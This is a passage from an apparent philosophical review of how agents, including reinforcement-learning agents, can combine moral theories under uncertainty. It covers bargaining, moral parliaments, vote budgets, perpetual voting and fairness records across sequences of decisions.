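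Some non-consequentialists reject this approach. They may hold that recklessly endangering someone wrongs that person even if no harm results. The moral value of an outcome then depends on how likely the alternatives were, which expected utility theory doesn't allow.

### When the fault lies with a theory

To find out whether a reversal comes from the aggregation rule or from a theory, we can ask what Alice would do if she were certain of each theory in turn. If she were certain of either the patient or the impatient theory, she would keep to her plan, so the reversal in the first example came from the way she combined them. If she were certain of the 5% limit, she would still be willing to fire a shot that her plan had excluded. The rule's inconsistency in that case comes from the theory itself, because there is nothing to combine.

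Discounting can produce an inherited reversal too. Suppose a theory divides the value of a benefit by one plus the number of periods until it arrives. At time 0, a benefit of 10 units at time 1 is worth 5, and a benefit of 18 units at time 2 is worth 6, so the later benefit ranks higher. At time 1, they are worth 10 and 9, so the earlier benefit ranks higher. Someone certain of this theory would reverse her plan, whatever rule she used for combining theories.

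A constant exchange rate doesn't correct such a theory. Suppose Alice has equal credence in the 5% limit and in a theory on which each shot is worth 10. For the first theory, she assigns −100 to anything that exceeds the limit and 0 to anything else, and she uses an exchange rate of one to one. Shooting both skiers scores 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 100 = −40, and shooting one scores 5, so she plans to shoot only one. But if she considers the shots separately, each scores 5, and she fires both. The consistency proof doesn't apply, because the first theory's value for a plan isn't an average of values she can assign to its parts.

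My Favourite Theory would avoid this reversal as long as the risk limit is not the favourite theory. Any rule that gives the limit some weight must specify whether the limit applies to single acts or to whole plans, and for how long Alice must count the risks she has already taken.

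## Should the theories settle a whole policy at once?

Under the risk limit, the verdict on each shot differed from the verdict on the pair. Aggregation rules can produce the same kind of conflict even when each theory is consistent on its own, which is the main reason to apply them to complete policies. An agent who does this calculates each policy's expected value conditional on each theory, applies her rule once, and carries out the policy it selects.

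Suppose Alice runs a small fund and must answer three applications. She has equal credence in three moral theories, each of which favours two of the applications and strongly objects to the other. Refusing an application is worth 0 on every theory.

| Theory (credence 1/3 each) | Approve X | Approve Y | Approve Z | Approve all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| T2 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
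| T3 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If Alice uses My Favourite Option on one application at a time, approval has a 2/3 chance of being right each time, so she approves all three, a package that no theory ranks first. Voting theorists call this the paradox of multiple elections, after a 1998 paper by Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker. With these figures, the package also violates plan dominance, because refusing everything would be better on every theory. Alice has received no news, and her credences have not changed.

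The Borda rule and the two normalizations lead to the same mistake, because each application involves only two options. If she instead applies range normalization to the eight possible packages, refusing everything scores 0.60, each theory's favourite package scores 0.47 and approving everything scores 0.40.

The same change helps in Case Two, where news raises Alice's credence in one view to 0.6 before she goes up or down. If she applies the Borda rule to the four plans at the start, going down at both nodes scores 1, each mixed plan scores 0 and going up at both scores −1, so she goes down at both. When she applied the rule at each node instead, she went up at both. In general, Alice can't choose a dominated plan if she applies a rule once to all her plans and that rule never picks an option when another is better on every theory.

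### One bargain or two?

Bargaining offers another way to combine theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard account of what people with conflicting interests would agree on. For two theories, the score of an option a is

N(a) = (W₁(a) − d₁)^C₁ × (W₂(a) − d₂)^C₂.

C₁ and C₂ are the credences in the two theories, and d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement point, meaning the value on each theory if there is no agreement. Alice picks the highest-scoring option among those at least as good as the disagreement point on both theories.

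She needs no exchange rate between the theories, because doubling one theory's numbers multiplies every score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. Dividing a theory into two identical versions also leaves the ranking unchanged, so she avoids the problem in My Favourite Theory that the result depends on how theories are counted.

Suppose Alice faces two decisions. Each offers an option worth 1 on T1 and 0 on T2, an option worth 0 on T1 and 1 on T2, and a compromise worth 0.4 on both. Her credences are equal and the disagreement point is 0 on both theories. If she bargains over one decision at a time, each one-sided option scores 0 and the compromise scores 0.4, so she compromises twice. If she bargains over both decisions together, she compares totals:

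| Choices | T1 | T2 | Nash score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise twice | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| T1's favourite once, T2's favourite once | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| T1's favourite once, compromise once | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| T1's favourite twice | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Taking turns is better on both theories, but separate bargains can't produce it.

So far, Alice has had to choose an option outright. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt let the agent randomize. A fair coin toss between the one-sided options then has an expected value of 0.5 on each theory, more than the compromise. Two separate tosses have an expected value of 1 on each theory, the same as taking turns. There is a 50% chance that both tosses favor the same theory, but this doesn't affect the value of the tosses on theories that satisfy expected utility theory.

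Lotteries don't remove the loss when the stakes differ. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny faces two choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support local homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which the choice of donation matters far more, and a common-sense theory, on which the choice about killing matters far more.

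| Jenny's choices | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | 10 |

With separate bargains, Jenny tosses a fair coin for each decision. All four combinations are then equally likely, so the average value is 0 under both theories. A single bargain over both decisions gives a value of 9 under each theory, because Jenny follows each theory on the decision where that theory's stakes are higher.

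Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, explain that separate Nash bargains fail because each maximizes some weighted sum of the theories' values, but the weights vary from one bargain to the next. If Alice chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1), writing T1's value first, the bargain gives the theories' units equal weight. If she chooses between (2, 0) and (0, 1), it gives a T2 unit twice the weight of a T1 unit. The bargains have her toss a coin for each decision, which yields an average of 1.5 on T1 and 1 on T2. Following T2 in the first decision and T1 in the second would yield 2 on T1 and still 1 on T2. Range normalization fails for the same reason, because its implied exchange rate between the theories also keeps changing.

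Even within a single donation, choosing separately how to spend each part can miss an option that both theories prefer. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine a donor, Jane, who is torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that bringing people into existence is wrong. If she divides her savings between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the two donations cancel out. Both theories rank spending the money on bed nets above this split. But however one half is spent, each theory ranks giving the other half to its own charity highest, so choosing separately for each half never leads to bed nets.

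### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) proposed a less formal version of the same approach, the parliamentary model, and described it as a kind of metaphor that left some details open. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) fills in many of them. The agent imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose compromises, and then each casts one vote.

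Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates should expect a lottery in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Even a large majority then has a reason to make concessions to a small party, because every vote for an option the majority dislikes raises that option's chance. After the imaginary vote, the agent takes the option with the most votes instead of holding the lottery, so she never ends up with something that hardly any delegates supported. Real politicians would eventually notice the deception, but Newberry and Ord can stipulate that the delegates don't.

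Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is ordering dinner. She has a credence of 0.4 in a theory that counts only human welfare and favours the pork pie, and 0.3 in one that also counts vertebrates and favours linguine with clams. She has 0.1 in one that counts all animals and favours lentil curry, and 0.2 in one that only forbids pork. My Favourite Theory selects the pie and My Favourite Option the linguine. In the parliament, 60 of the 100 delegates strongly oppose the pie, some also oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. Newberry and Ord think the curry would probably win.

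They count this readiness to compromise as an advantage over expected choiceworthiness. On their view, an option that is fairly good on both theories can be more appropriate than two options that are each barely acceptable on one of them. No constant exchange rate could select the 0.4 compromise in Alice's example, because whatever the rate, one of the two one-sided options has a higher weighted sum. But choosing that compromise in both decisions left Alice with 0.8 on each theory instead of 1.

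It therefore matters how many decisions the parliament makes at once. Suppose it meets at node *a* of Case Two, with 60 delegates for the partial view, who favour going up, and 40 for the impartial view, who favour going down. With only two options, any change in the odds that helps one party hurts the other, so they have nothing to trade. Going up wins by 60 votes to 40. The same happens at node *b* with the parties reversed, and Alice follows the dominated plan.

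If the parliament meets before the news, each party has 50 delegates. Without a deal, the agent is equally likely to go up only at *a* or only at *b*, which is worth 3.7 on each view. Going down at both nodes is worth 4 on each view, so the delegates can agree on it.

Newberry and Ord accept that separate sittings can produce a dominated sequence of decisions. The problem shrinks as the parliament considers more decisions together, and disappears if it settles everything in one sitting, but they regard a single sitting as intractable. They recommend convening the parliament when common sense suggests, such as when the moral stakes are significant and the options are fairly clear. In Case Two, following this advice could easily mean convening it too late, since Alice has nothing to decide until she has read the news. Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing*, which explores a similar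 internal bargain, also lists how grand the bargains should be among its open problems.

### What happens if there is no agreement?

When people bargain, the disagreement point is what would actually happen if the talks failed. Moral theories don't hold talks, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have to choose one. They consider several candidates:

- the lowest value that any available option has on each theory;
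- the lowest value on each theory among Pareto-optimal options, meaning those that can't be improved on one theory without a loss on another;
- a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals its credence;
- something fixed independently of the options' moral values, such as doing nothing.

If the disagreement point is set at each theory's lowest value among all options, an option that nobody wants can still affect the outcome. In one of their examples, a grant-maker receives a proposal to inject rats with randomly chosen chemicals. He would never fund it, but it lowers the disagreement point for the theory that counts animal suffering. Taking the lowest value among only the Pareto-optimal options prevents this. They point out that normalization could also exclude the other options, so this isn't a special advantage of bargaining.

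An independent disagreement point can give a theory with little credence surprising power. Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.99 in T1 and 0.01 in T2, and she can choose (1, 0), (0, 1) or any lottery over them, where each pair lists the value on T1 and then on T2. If the disagreement point is (0, 0), T2's option gets a 1% chance. If the disagreement point is instead doing nothing, and that would be a disaster worth −100 on T1, T2's option is chosen with certainty. T1 has a weak bargaining position because both options are almost equally good on T1 compared with the disaster. Bargaining therefore limits fanaticism only if the disagreement point is suitable.

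To settle a whole policy at once, Alice has to specify what she would do in every situation if the theories never reached an agreement. What she specifies makes little difference in Case Two, where going down at both nodes comes out best whether she uses the lowest values among the Pareto-optimal plans (2.8 on each view) or the lottery (3.7 on each).

The 2019 draft tentatively ranks bargaining below expected choiceworthiness with a normalized exchange rate, partly because bargaining's result depends on how the agent divides up her decisions. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, calls the choice between the two an open question.

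### Drawing a theory once or at every step

Alice could also settle her whole policy by drawing one theory at random, with each theory's chance equal to her credence in it, and following that theory's best policy from then on. Or she could draw again before every action. Both methods give each theory the same average share of decisions, but the results can be very different.

Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.001 favours an irreversible act that all the other theories oppose, and the act is available at every step. If Alice draws a theory once, there is a 0.1% chance that she will do it. If she draws at each of 1,000 steps, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and later draws can't undo the act.

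Repeated draws can also make an agent abandon a plan halfway. In the guard problem, an agent with a credence of 0.4 in utilitarianism and 0.6 in deontology has to lie before it can push the large man and save five people. If it draws a theory once, it either lies and pushes or does neither. If it draws before each action, there is a 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% chance that it draws utilitarianism and lies, then draws deontology and refuses to push.

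With the figures used earlier for that problem, drawing twice is worth −4.36 on utilitarianism and −1.04 on deontology. A single draw that gave utilitarianism only a 17% chance would be worth −4.32 and −0.85. The single draw is better on both theories because it never leads to a pointless lie.

In Case Two, however, a single draw selects one of the mixed plans. No other plan dominates the one selected, but before the draw is held, it is worth only 3.7 on each view, less than going down at both nodes. Alice must also follow one theory for the rest of her life because of a random event that gave her no evidence about morality. She will be tempted to draw again the first time the result seems wrong.

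Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a related worry about bargaining. When each extra pound a donor gives to a charity does as much good as the last, dividing the money between two charities gets the same Nash score as tossing a weighted coin to decide which one gets it all. They doubt that people who feel drawn to dividing their donations would be just as happy with the coin.

### How renegotiation undoes the bargain

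Suppose Alice agrees to take turns and follows T1 in the first decision. At the second decision, she bargains from scratch, considering only the options in front of her. The compromise again scores 0.4 and the one-sided options 0, so she compromises. The totals are now 1.4 on T1 and 0.4 on T2. The gain on T1 from the first decision remains, but the total on T2 is less than half of what it would have been if she had kept to the agreement.

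If she foresees this, she won't take turns. She knows that the second decision will add 0.4 to each theory whatever she does now. Following T1 first would therefore lead to (1.4, 0.4), and compromising would lead to (0.8, 0.8), which has the higher Nash score. So she compromises both times, just as she would if she considered each decision separately.

Lotteries don't prevent this in Jenny's case. Under the joint bargain, she lets two people die and then spends the money on reducing extinction risk. If she reopens the question of the money after the first choice, she tosses a coin for it. The expected value is then −0.5 on total utilitarianism and 9.5 on the common-sense theory, instead of 9 on both. If she knows from the start that she will reopen it, she tosses a coin for the first choice too, and the expected value on each theory falls from 9 to 0.

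People who make such a deal can sign a contract, but no court can enforce a deal between Alice's theories, and Alice herself would have to keep the deal she wants to reopen. She could be resolute and keep to the policy anyway. She could also include past gains in the second bargain, for instance by keeping a ledger. Following T2 would then bring the totals to (1, 1), while compromising would bring them to (1.4, 0.4), so she would follow T2 as agreed.

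A record of past gains does not help in Case Two, because Alice reaches only one of the two nodes. Going down at both would mean acting against the partial view at *a* and against the impartial view at *b*. If she reaches *a*, she has to act against the more credible view, even though she has not acted against the other view and never will. Her only reason for doing so is what she would have done at *b*, so she violates separability.

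### Why should the starting point have authority?

Gustafsson objects to resolute choice partly because it makes one moment special. Suppose Alice adopts her policy before the news in Case Two, and her twin first thinks about the matter at node *a*. At that node they have the same evidence, credences and options, but Alice goes down because of her policy, while her twin goes up.

A defender can say that the moment before the news matters because it is the last time both branches are still possible, and so the last chance to trade one against the other. This explains why Alice should make the plan then, but not why she should carry it out once she is at *a* and the other half of the trade can no longer happen.

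A better answer uses the bargain to find an exchange rate between the theories' values. Hänni and Popper point out that if an agent can randomize, any Pareto-optimal result maximizes some weighted sum of those values. In Case Two, going down at both nodes is best at a rate of one to one. If Alice takes that rate from the bargain and uses it from then on, she goes down at *a* because she thinks it better, so she needn't be resolute.

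Part of the objection remains, because the rate still depends on which options she had when she bargained, including some she has since lost. If she had started later, she might have arrived at a different rate. This is the familiar problem of an arbitrary exchange rate, but she no longer has to act against her own judgement.

The weighted sum also doesn't always determine what to do. In the example with two identical decisions, (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) have the same sum when the theories are weighted equally. After following T1 once, Alice could follow it again without lowering the sum. To break the tie, she needs to remember her plan, which is much less demanding than keeping to a plan she now thinks is worse.

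An agent can also change today's rule instead of binding tomorrow's choice. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) studies a decision-maker who consults experts with different factual beliefs. If the experts agree, she follows them. Otherwise, she picks the policy whose lowest expected result across the experts is highest. When she knows that more information is coming, she may make a choice today that she will regret after the experts update their beliefs.

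Their solution is to add imaginary experts, whose beliefs combine what the real ones expect to learn with what they would believe after learning it. Today's choice is then consistent with tomorrow's. But a larger group agrees less often, so the decision-maker has to rely more on the pessimistic rule. The result applies to experts who have different beliefs about facts but the same values, so it doesn't directly solve Alice's problem.

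### Does a fixed policy ignore moral evidence?

Gustafsson's other objection is that resolute choice ignores moral evidence. This doesn't apply to a policy that includes a response to each piece of foreseen news, as Alice's plan for the article on duties to strangers did.

Hänni and Popper describe such policies by adapting the theorem of Desai, Critch and Russell on agents with several owners. They treat moral intuitions as observations that theories predict more or less well. In their model, a policy is Pareto optimal only if each theory's weight, like each owner's weight in the original theorem, changes according to how well the theory has predicted the agent's intuitions. An agent who commits to one theory forever satisfies this condition, because the other theories start with a weight of 0. An agent who keeps switching to whichever theory she currently favours generally doesn't satisfy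 it.

Suppose Alice starts with equal weights for a theory on which animals matter and one on which they don't. She considers whether it would be wrong to eat meat for dinner. The first theory gives a 90% chance that it will seem wrong to her, and the second gives 30%. If it does seem wrong, her weights become 3 to 1 in favor of the first theory. Her policy included this change from the start, so she can respond to the evidence without abandoning the policy.

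Later she considers a late-night meat snack, and that seems wrong too. If animals don't matter, both intuitions probably come from the same error, so the second adds little evidence. Counting it as independent would raise the ratio to 9 to 1. Hänni and Popper warn that an agent who counted intuitions this way could drive a theory's weight towards zero just by asking herself the same question repeatedly.

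A policy can't include a response to an argument that Alice has never imagined. If she discovers a new theory after the first of her two decisions, dynamic consistency doesn't require her to keep to the old plan. She has to redo the bargain between her theories, and it isn't clear whether a deal made without the new theory should apply to it.

Alice can still take possible surprises into account. Suppose that, with probability q, a surprise will cancel the agreement to take turns and she will compromise in the second decision. If she follows T1 first, the agreement is worth 1 + 0.4q on T1 and 1 − 0.6q on T2. This is better on both theories than compromising twice, which is worth 0.8 on each, as long as q is below 1/3. If she tosses a coin to decide which theory goes first, the agreement is worth 1 − 0.1q on each, which is always above 0.8. The possibility that she will revise her credences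 in ways she can't foresee is therefore a reason to share the risk, but not necessarily to decide everything separately.

### Are there too many policies?

Suppose Alice will make ten yes-or-no decisions, with one yes-or-no piece of news between each decision and the next. Her policy has to cover 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 situations. There are 2¹⁰²³ such policies, or roughly 1 followed by 308 zeros, so she can't compare them one at a time.

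She doesn't always have to. Suppose the value of each answer depends only on the news so far, not on her earlier answers. If she can randomize, a policy is a list of 1,023 probabilities of saying yes. Each theory's expected value is a weighted sum of these probabilities plus a constant. The logarithm of the Nash score is then a concave function of the list, so a computer can find the best policy through repeated small improvements, without getting stuck at a policy that is only better than those close to it.

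A similar method works for a reinforcement learning agent if its designers know how the environment behaves. They replace the probabilities of saying yes with how often the agent takes each action in each state. The number of unknowns then depends on the number of states and actions rather than the number of policies.

This makes a large, well-defined problem manageable, but it doesn't help Alice list the situations she may face over the rest of her life or work out what each theory implies in them. She could use a rough guide instead. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that it seems appropriate, in each choice, to give priority to the theories on which that choice has higher stakes than the agent's other choices. In Jenny's case, this guide gives the same result as the full bargain, and she only has to compare the importance of her choices within each theory. But she still needs some idea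 of which choices lie ahead. If she expects a more important choice that never comes, she may give a theory low priority now and never make up for it later.

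## Should the theories carry budgets or a record of past decisions?

To settle a whole policy at once, Alice has to know which decisions lie ahead. She could instead decide one step at a time and let each choice depend on her trajectory so far. In each of the two identical decisions from before, she can follow T1 for (1, 0), follow T2 for (0, 1), or compromise for (0.4, 0.4). Suppose her credences are equal and she has already followed T1 once. A rule without memory multiplies the two values of each option, while a rule with memory first adds them to the (1, 0) she already has.

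| Second choice | Product without memory | Running totals | Product of totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow T1 | 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Follow T2 | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.16 | (1.4, 0.4) | 0.56 |

With the record, Alice takes turns without any agreement, but the record alone doesn't make her start taking turns. At the first decision both totals are 0, so the compromise wins by 0.16 to 0. She then compromises again, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 is more than 1.4 × 0.4 = 0.56.

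She can avoid this by predicting that following T1 now will make her follow T2 next, or by opening both accounts with a large enough positive balance. If each starts at 1, following T1 first scores 2 × 1 = 2 and compromising scores 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96, so she takes turns. This works for any opening balance above 0.8 but not for lower ones.

### A limited budget of votes

In Nash voting, the second method that Ecoffet and Lehman tested, each theory has a budget of votes for a whole episode. A separate neural network for each theory learns to vote to maximize choiceworthiness according to that theory. At every step, the networks cast votes of any size for or against each action. The agent multiplies the votes by its credences, takes the action with the highest total and deducts the cost of the votes from the budgets. If a network's votes would exceed its remaining budget, the agent scales them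 down to fit, which leaves the network no budget for the rest of the episode. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no network could do better by changing only its own votes.

Every theory gets the same budget, and credence matters only when the agent scales the votes. If budgets are instead proportional to credence, and each vote uses up the square of its size, splitting a theory into versions can change the winner. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.4 in deontology and 0.6 in utilitarianism. The largest votes the two theories can cast are √0.4 = 0.63 and √0.6 = 0.77, so utilitarianism wins. If the designer then splits deontology into two versions with a credence of 0.2 each, they can cast 2 × √0.2 = 0.89 between them, and deontology wins.

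In the classic trolley problem, the theory with more credence always prevailed, however many people were on the track, because both networks spent their whole budgets on the only decision. Case Two also has a single vote after the news, so an agent using this method would go up at both nodes and follow the dominated plan.

When each episode contained two trolley problems, the agent became partly sensitive to the stakes. During the first problem, the networks had no information about how many people the second would involve. If the first put few people at risk, it made sense to save votes for the second, where the stakes would probably be higher.

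In the test with three options, the agent never diverted the trolley towards two people, apart from small artifacts in the results. The network for the more credible theory could always counter its opponent and impose its preferred option. The agent sometimes compromised when Ecoffet and Lehman randomly varied the opponent's goals during training, so that neither network had information about which opponent it faced.

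Nash voting had two advantages over variance voting and Q-learning. The doomsday button didn't affect its other choices, and it rarely told the pointless lie to the guard. But training was often unstable. When each episode contained the three-option problem twice, the results never settled, and it is unclear whether a stable equilibrium exists. Squaring the cost of votes made the instability worse and brought back the pointless lie.

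Ecoffet and Lehman also worry, though they did not test this, that a network might learn to use up a rival theory's budget by creating situations that could turn out badly on that theory. Suppose T1's network steers the agent towards a choice that hardly matters on T1 but could be disastrous on T2. T2's network has to use votes to prevent the disaster and has few left for a later decision. If both networks learn to do this, both theories may do worse than if neither had.

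The economist Alessandra Casella's storable votes also let voters save votes for later decisions. This would work well for Jenny, who had to decide whether to kill one person to save two and where to donate $1 million. Suppose each of her theories receives one vote per decision. Total utilitarianism has little at stake in the killing decision, so Jenny can save its vote for the donation. Common-sense morality then wins the killing decision by one vote to none, and utilitarianism wins the donation by two to one. Jenny gets 9 on each theory, the same as in the full bargain. But Lackner and Maly (2021) note in *Perpetual Voting: The Axiomatic Lens* that this method is fair only if voters save and use their votes strategically. Jenny would have to work out a good strategy for each theory that takes the other's strategy into account.

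### Dividing the resources themselves

Harry Lloyd's Property Rights Theory, developed in 2022, models each moral theory as an imaginary owner with a share of the agent's resources equal to her credence in that theory. A donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours fighting climate change would split her donations 60 to 40. If the options can't be divided, a lottery weighted in the same proportions selects which owner decides.

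The owners can also trade and make contracts about the future. In one example, an agent with equal credence in two theories has 100 units of a resource now and will receive another 100 later. She can spend the first 100 on D or E, and the second 100 on E or F.

| Spending one unit on | Value on T1 | Value on T2 |
|---|---|---|
| D (now only) | 10 | 1 |
| E (now or later) | 2 | 2 |
| F (later only) | 1 | 10 |

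If each owner spends half the resources each time on its own favourite, the total value is 750 by each theory's measure. If the owners agree to put everything into D now and everything into F later, the total is 1,100 by each measure. The agent can therefore give each theory more influence where it has more at stake, without comparing the theories' units.

These contracts determine what the agent ought to do, regardless of what she has already done. Suppose Alice's two owners agree that she will follow T1 first and T2 second, but she mistakenly follows T2 first. Lloyd holds that an earlier failure doesn't change what is appropriate later, so she should follow T2 again and end with (0, 2). Under the product of running totals, she should instead follow T1 and end with (1, 1).

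### Voting with a memory

Ordinary majority voting allows the same people to lose every time. Lackner (2020), in *Perpetual Voting*, proposed rules that take past decisions into account and compared them using formal conditions and computer simulations. In each round, voters approve one or more options, and the option with the greatest total weight of approvals wins. The rules differ in how they adjust the weights:

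- Perpetual PAV gives a voter a weight of 1 divided by one more than the number of past decisions that satisfied her.
- Perpetual Reset adds 1 to a voter's weight after each disappointment and returns it to 1 when she is satisfied.
- Perpetual Consensus moves weight from voters who have often been satisfied to those who have been satisfied less.

To apply these rules to moral theories, we can represent a credence of 0.6 in T1 by three voters and 0.4 in T2 by two. Suppose the same conflict arises five times. T1 wins every time under ordinary voting. Under Perpetual PAV, T1 wins the first round by 3 to 2. Each of its voters' weights then falls to 1/2, so T2 wins the second by 2 to 1.5. After five rounds, T1 has won three times and T2 twice.

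Lackner and Maly call this property simple proportionality. It requires that if preferences never change and there are as many rounds as voters, each group gets its way as many times as it has members. They also consider a limit on how many rounds in a row any voter can lose, and a condition that unanimous decisions should not affect other decisions. Perpetual Consensus meets all three conditions. Perpetual PAV meets only the first, since its weights depend only on the number of wins, and a long winning streak can lead to an equally long run of defeats.

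Unanimous decisions matter a great deal because moral theories agree about most of everyday life. Suppose T1 has won once in the five-voter example, so T2 would win the next conflict. Alice then makes two decisions on which the theories agree, such as returning a lost wallet and not kicking a dog. Under Perpetual PAV, T1's three voters then have a weight of 1/4 each and T2's two have 1/3 each, so T1 wins the next conflict by 0.75 to 0.67. Alice could therefore change the verdict by counting more of her routine decisions.

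A limit on consecutive defeats is also more dangerous when the voters are theories rather than people. Lackner proved that, with n voters, no voter loses 2n − 2 times in a row under Perpetual Reset. If one voter in a hundred represents a theory with a credence of 0.01, that voter must win at least once in any 198 consecutive decisions. If the theory favours an irreversible act at every step, the agent is certain to perform it, whereas drawing a theory at random at each step leaves some chance of avoiding it.

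Approvals also don't show how much each decision matters to each theory. Suppose Jenny uses Perpetual PAV or Perpetual Reset with one voter per theory, and utilitarianism wins the decision about killing on a tie-break. Common-sense morality then has more weight and wins the decision about donating. Jenny kills one person and supports local homeless people, which is worth −9 on both theories. Letting two people die and reducing extinction risk would have been worth 9 on both.

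*Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting* later extended the framework by identifying two rules with strong guarantees of proportionality. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) extended it to voters who miss some decisions, using delegates that predict their opinions. These delegates could not vote on behalf of a theory that has no view on a decision, because there would be no opinion to predict.

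### Learning agents that keep a record

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, brought the same concern to reinforcement learning. Suppose two countries will each receive 40,000 vaccine doses over four months. Under one plan, the first country gets all its doses before the second gets any, while under another, both get some every month. The totals are the same, but the first plan seems less fair while the second country waits.

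The framework has three parts. A status function measures how well each party has done so far, an aggregation function combines those measures into a score, and a filter determines when to check. A designer can check only at the end, at regular intervals, after every step, or whenever some condition is met, such as the delivery of another million doses.

An agent needs a memory to follow such a scheme, because its current situation doesn't show who has already received what. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when the status function has finitely many values and a finite-state machine can compute its value from the history. Running totals don't qualify in general, since they can grow without limit, but this may not matter for an agent that runs for a limited time.

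FairQCM is a version of Q-learning that makes better use of experience. After each real step, it calculates what the agent would have experienced if it had taken the same step with a different record of past decisions. The simplest version provably converges to the best policy under the standard conditions for Q-learning.

In one simulation, a shop baked a doughnut at each of 100 steps and gave it to one of five customers, wasting it if that customer wasn't at the counter. The reward was the sum of the logarithms of one plus each customer's doughnuts so far, which amounts to adding 1 to each customer's total and multiplying the results. FairQCM scored higher than the other learning agents, including one with a recurrent network that had to learn what to remember. It also did best in a lending simulation that penalized differences in the number of loans to two groups. Every method in that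 simulation reached the bank's 10% profit target.

Alice could use a record and still be dynamically consistent if the record is part of her state and the scores work like ordinary rewards. She might still violate plan dominance, partly because the result depends on when she checks the record.

Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, apply the framework to AI systems that serve people with conflicting values. They propose temporal pluralism, in which a system reflects different people's values at different times. In their example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends. After every ten meals, it counts how often each friend has had their preferred type of food, and its final score is the product of all these counts. The paper reports no experiments and leaves open which scheme would be best.

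If Alice used this scheme and checked after each of her two decisions, taking turns would score 0, because T2 would have gained nothing after the first decision. Compromising twice would score 0.16 × 0.64 = 0.10, so she would compromise and get 0.8 on each theory instead of 1. If she checked only at the end, she would take turns. Unless a theory discounts the future, the order of turns makes no difference on that theory, whereas people may reasonably mind waiting for vaccines.

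### Does a theory that lost earlier have a claim now?

A child who has had no doughnuts can complain, but a moral theory isn't helped or harmed by whether Alice follows it. Ecoffet and Lehman remark that assigning credences to the theories suggests that only one of them may be true. If T1 is true, nothing was lost when Alice acted against T2 in earlier decisions, and compensating T2 now would be a mistake.

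Alice may have wronged people according to T2, and they may have a claim to compensation. But if T2 includes a duty to make amends, making amends is already more choiceworthy on T2. Also giving T2 itself a claim would count the same wrong twice.

A better argument for keeping a record is that it protects Alice against acting badly all her life. If she always follows T1, she has an even chance of ending with 2 or with 0 by the standard of the true theory. If she takes turns, she is certain to end with 1. Lloyd points out that such risks don't average out as they do over many rolls of a die. If a theory is right about one choice, it is right about every other choice of exactly the same kind, so a mistaken choice will be mistaken every time she makes it.

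Maximizing the product of totals expresses this caution. With credences as exponents, it is equivalent to maximizing

C₁ × log(total on T1) + C₂ × log(total on T2),

where each further unit on a theory adds less than the one before. The theories themselves needn't value units in this way. On T2, the second unit is worth as much as the first.

The mismatch can make an agent violate plan dominance. Suppose Alice faces a single decision between a compromise worth (0.4, 0.4) and a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1). If her accounts start at 0, the compromise gives a product of 0.16, while the toss gives 0 however the coin lands. She therefore compromises, although the toss has an expected value of 0.5 on both theories. With opening balances of 1, she would choose the toss here, but she would still reject it for a compromise worth 0.45 on both theories.

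She could multiply the expected totals instead, which favours the toss by 0.25 to 0.16. But if the coin then selects T1 and the compromise is still available, she will switch to the compromise. So she either accepts a plan that is worse according to both theories or adopts the better plan and later abandons it.

A weighted sum with constant weights avoids this problem, but past totals don't affect how it ranks the remaining options, because they add the same amount to each. The record can at most break ties, as Alice's memory of her plan did earlier.

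### When do the accounts start?

Alice's opening balances can matter more than her credences. Suppose both accounts began at 0, she has followed T1 once, and her credence in T2 then falls to 0.01. Following T1 again would still score 0, because T2's total would stay at 0 and 0 raised to any positive power is 0. She therefore compromises, even though she has almost given up T2. If both accounts had begun at 1, she would follow T1.

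The agent also has to decide how far back the record should go. Suppose she has eaten meat for thirty years and now starts to take seriously a theory on which this was gravely wrong. If the record covers her whole life, the theory starts with an enormous deficit and may determine her choices for years. If the record starts today, the theory has no deficit, but two people with the same credences and options may have to act differently only because one started her record earlier.

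Letting old entries fade would reduce these differences. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes this for learning agents, so that the record stays within fixed limits however long the agent runs. For example, if no decision adds more than 1 and the record keeps 90% of its value at each decision, no total can exceed 10. But if Alice's record fades too quickly, she won't take turns. After following T1, she follows T2 next only if the record keeps more than about 27% of its value.

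### What happens when her credences change?

If Alice keeps the old balances, a theory she has rejected may still affect her choices. Lloyd objects that the "dead hand" of past credences should not govern her, and proposes reconstructing the accounts each time, so that she does what would have been appropriate if she had always had her present credences and evidence.

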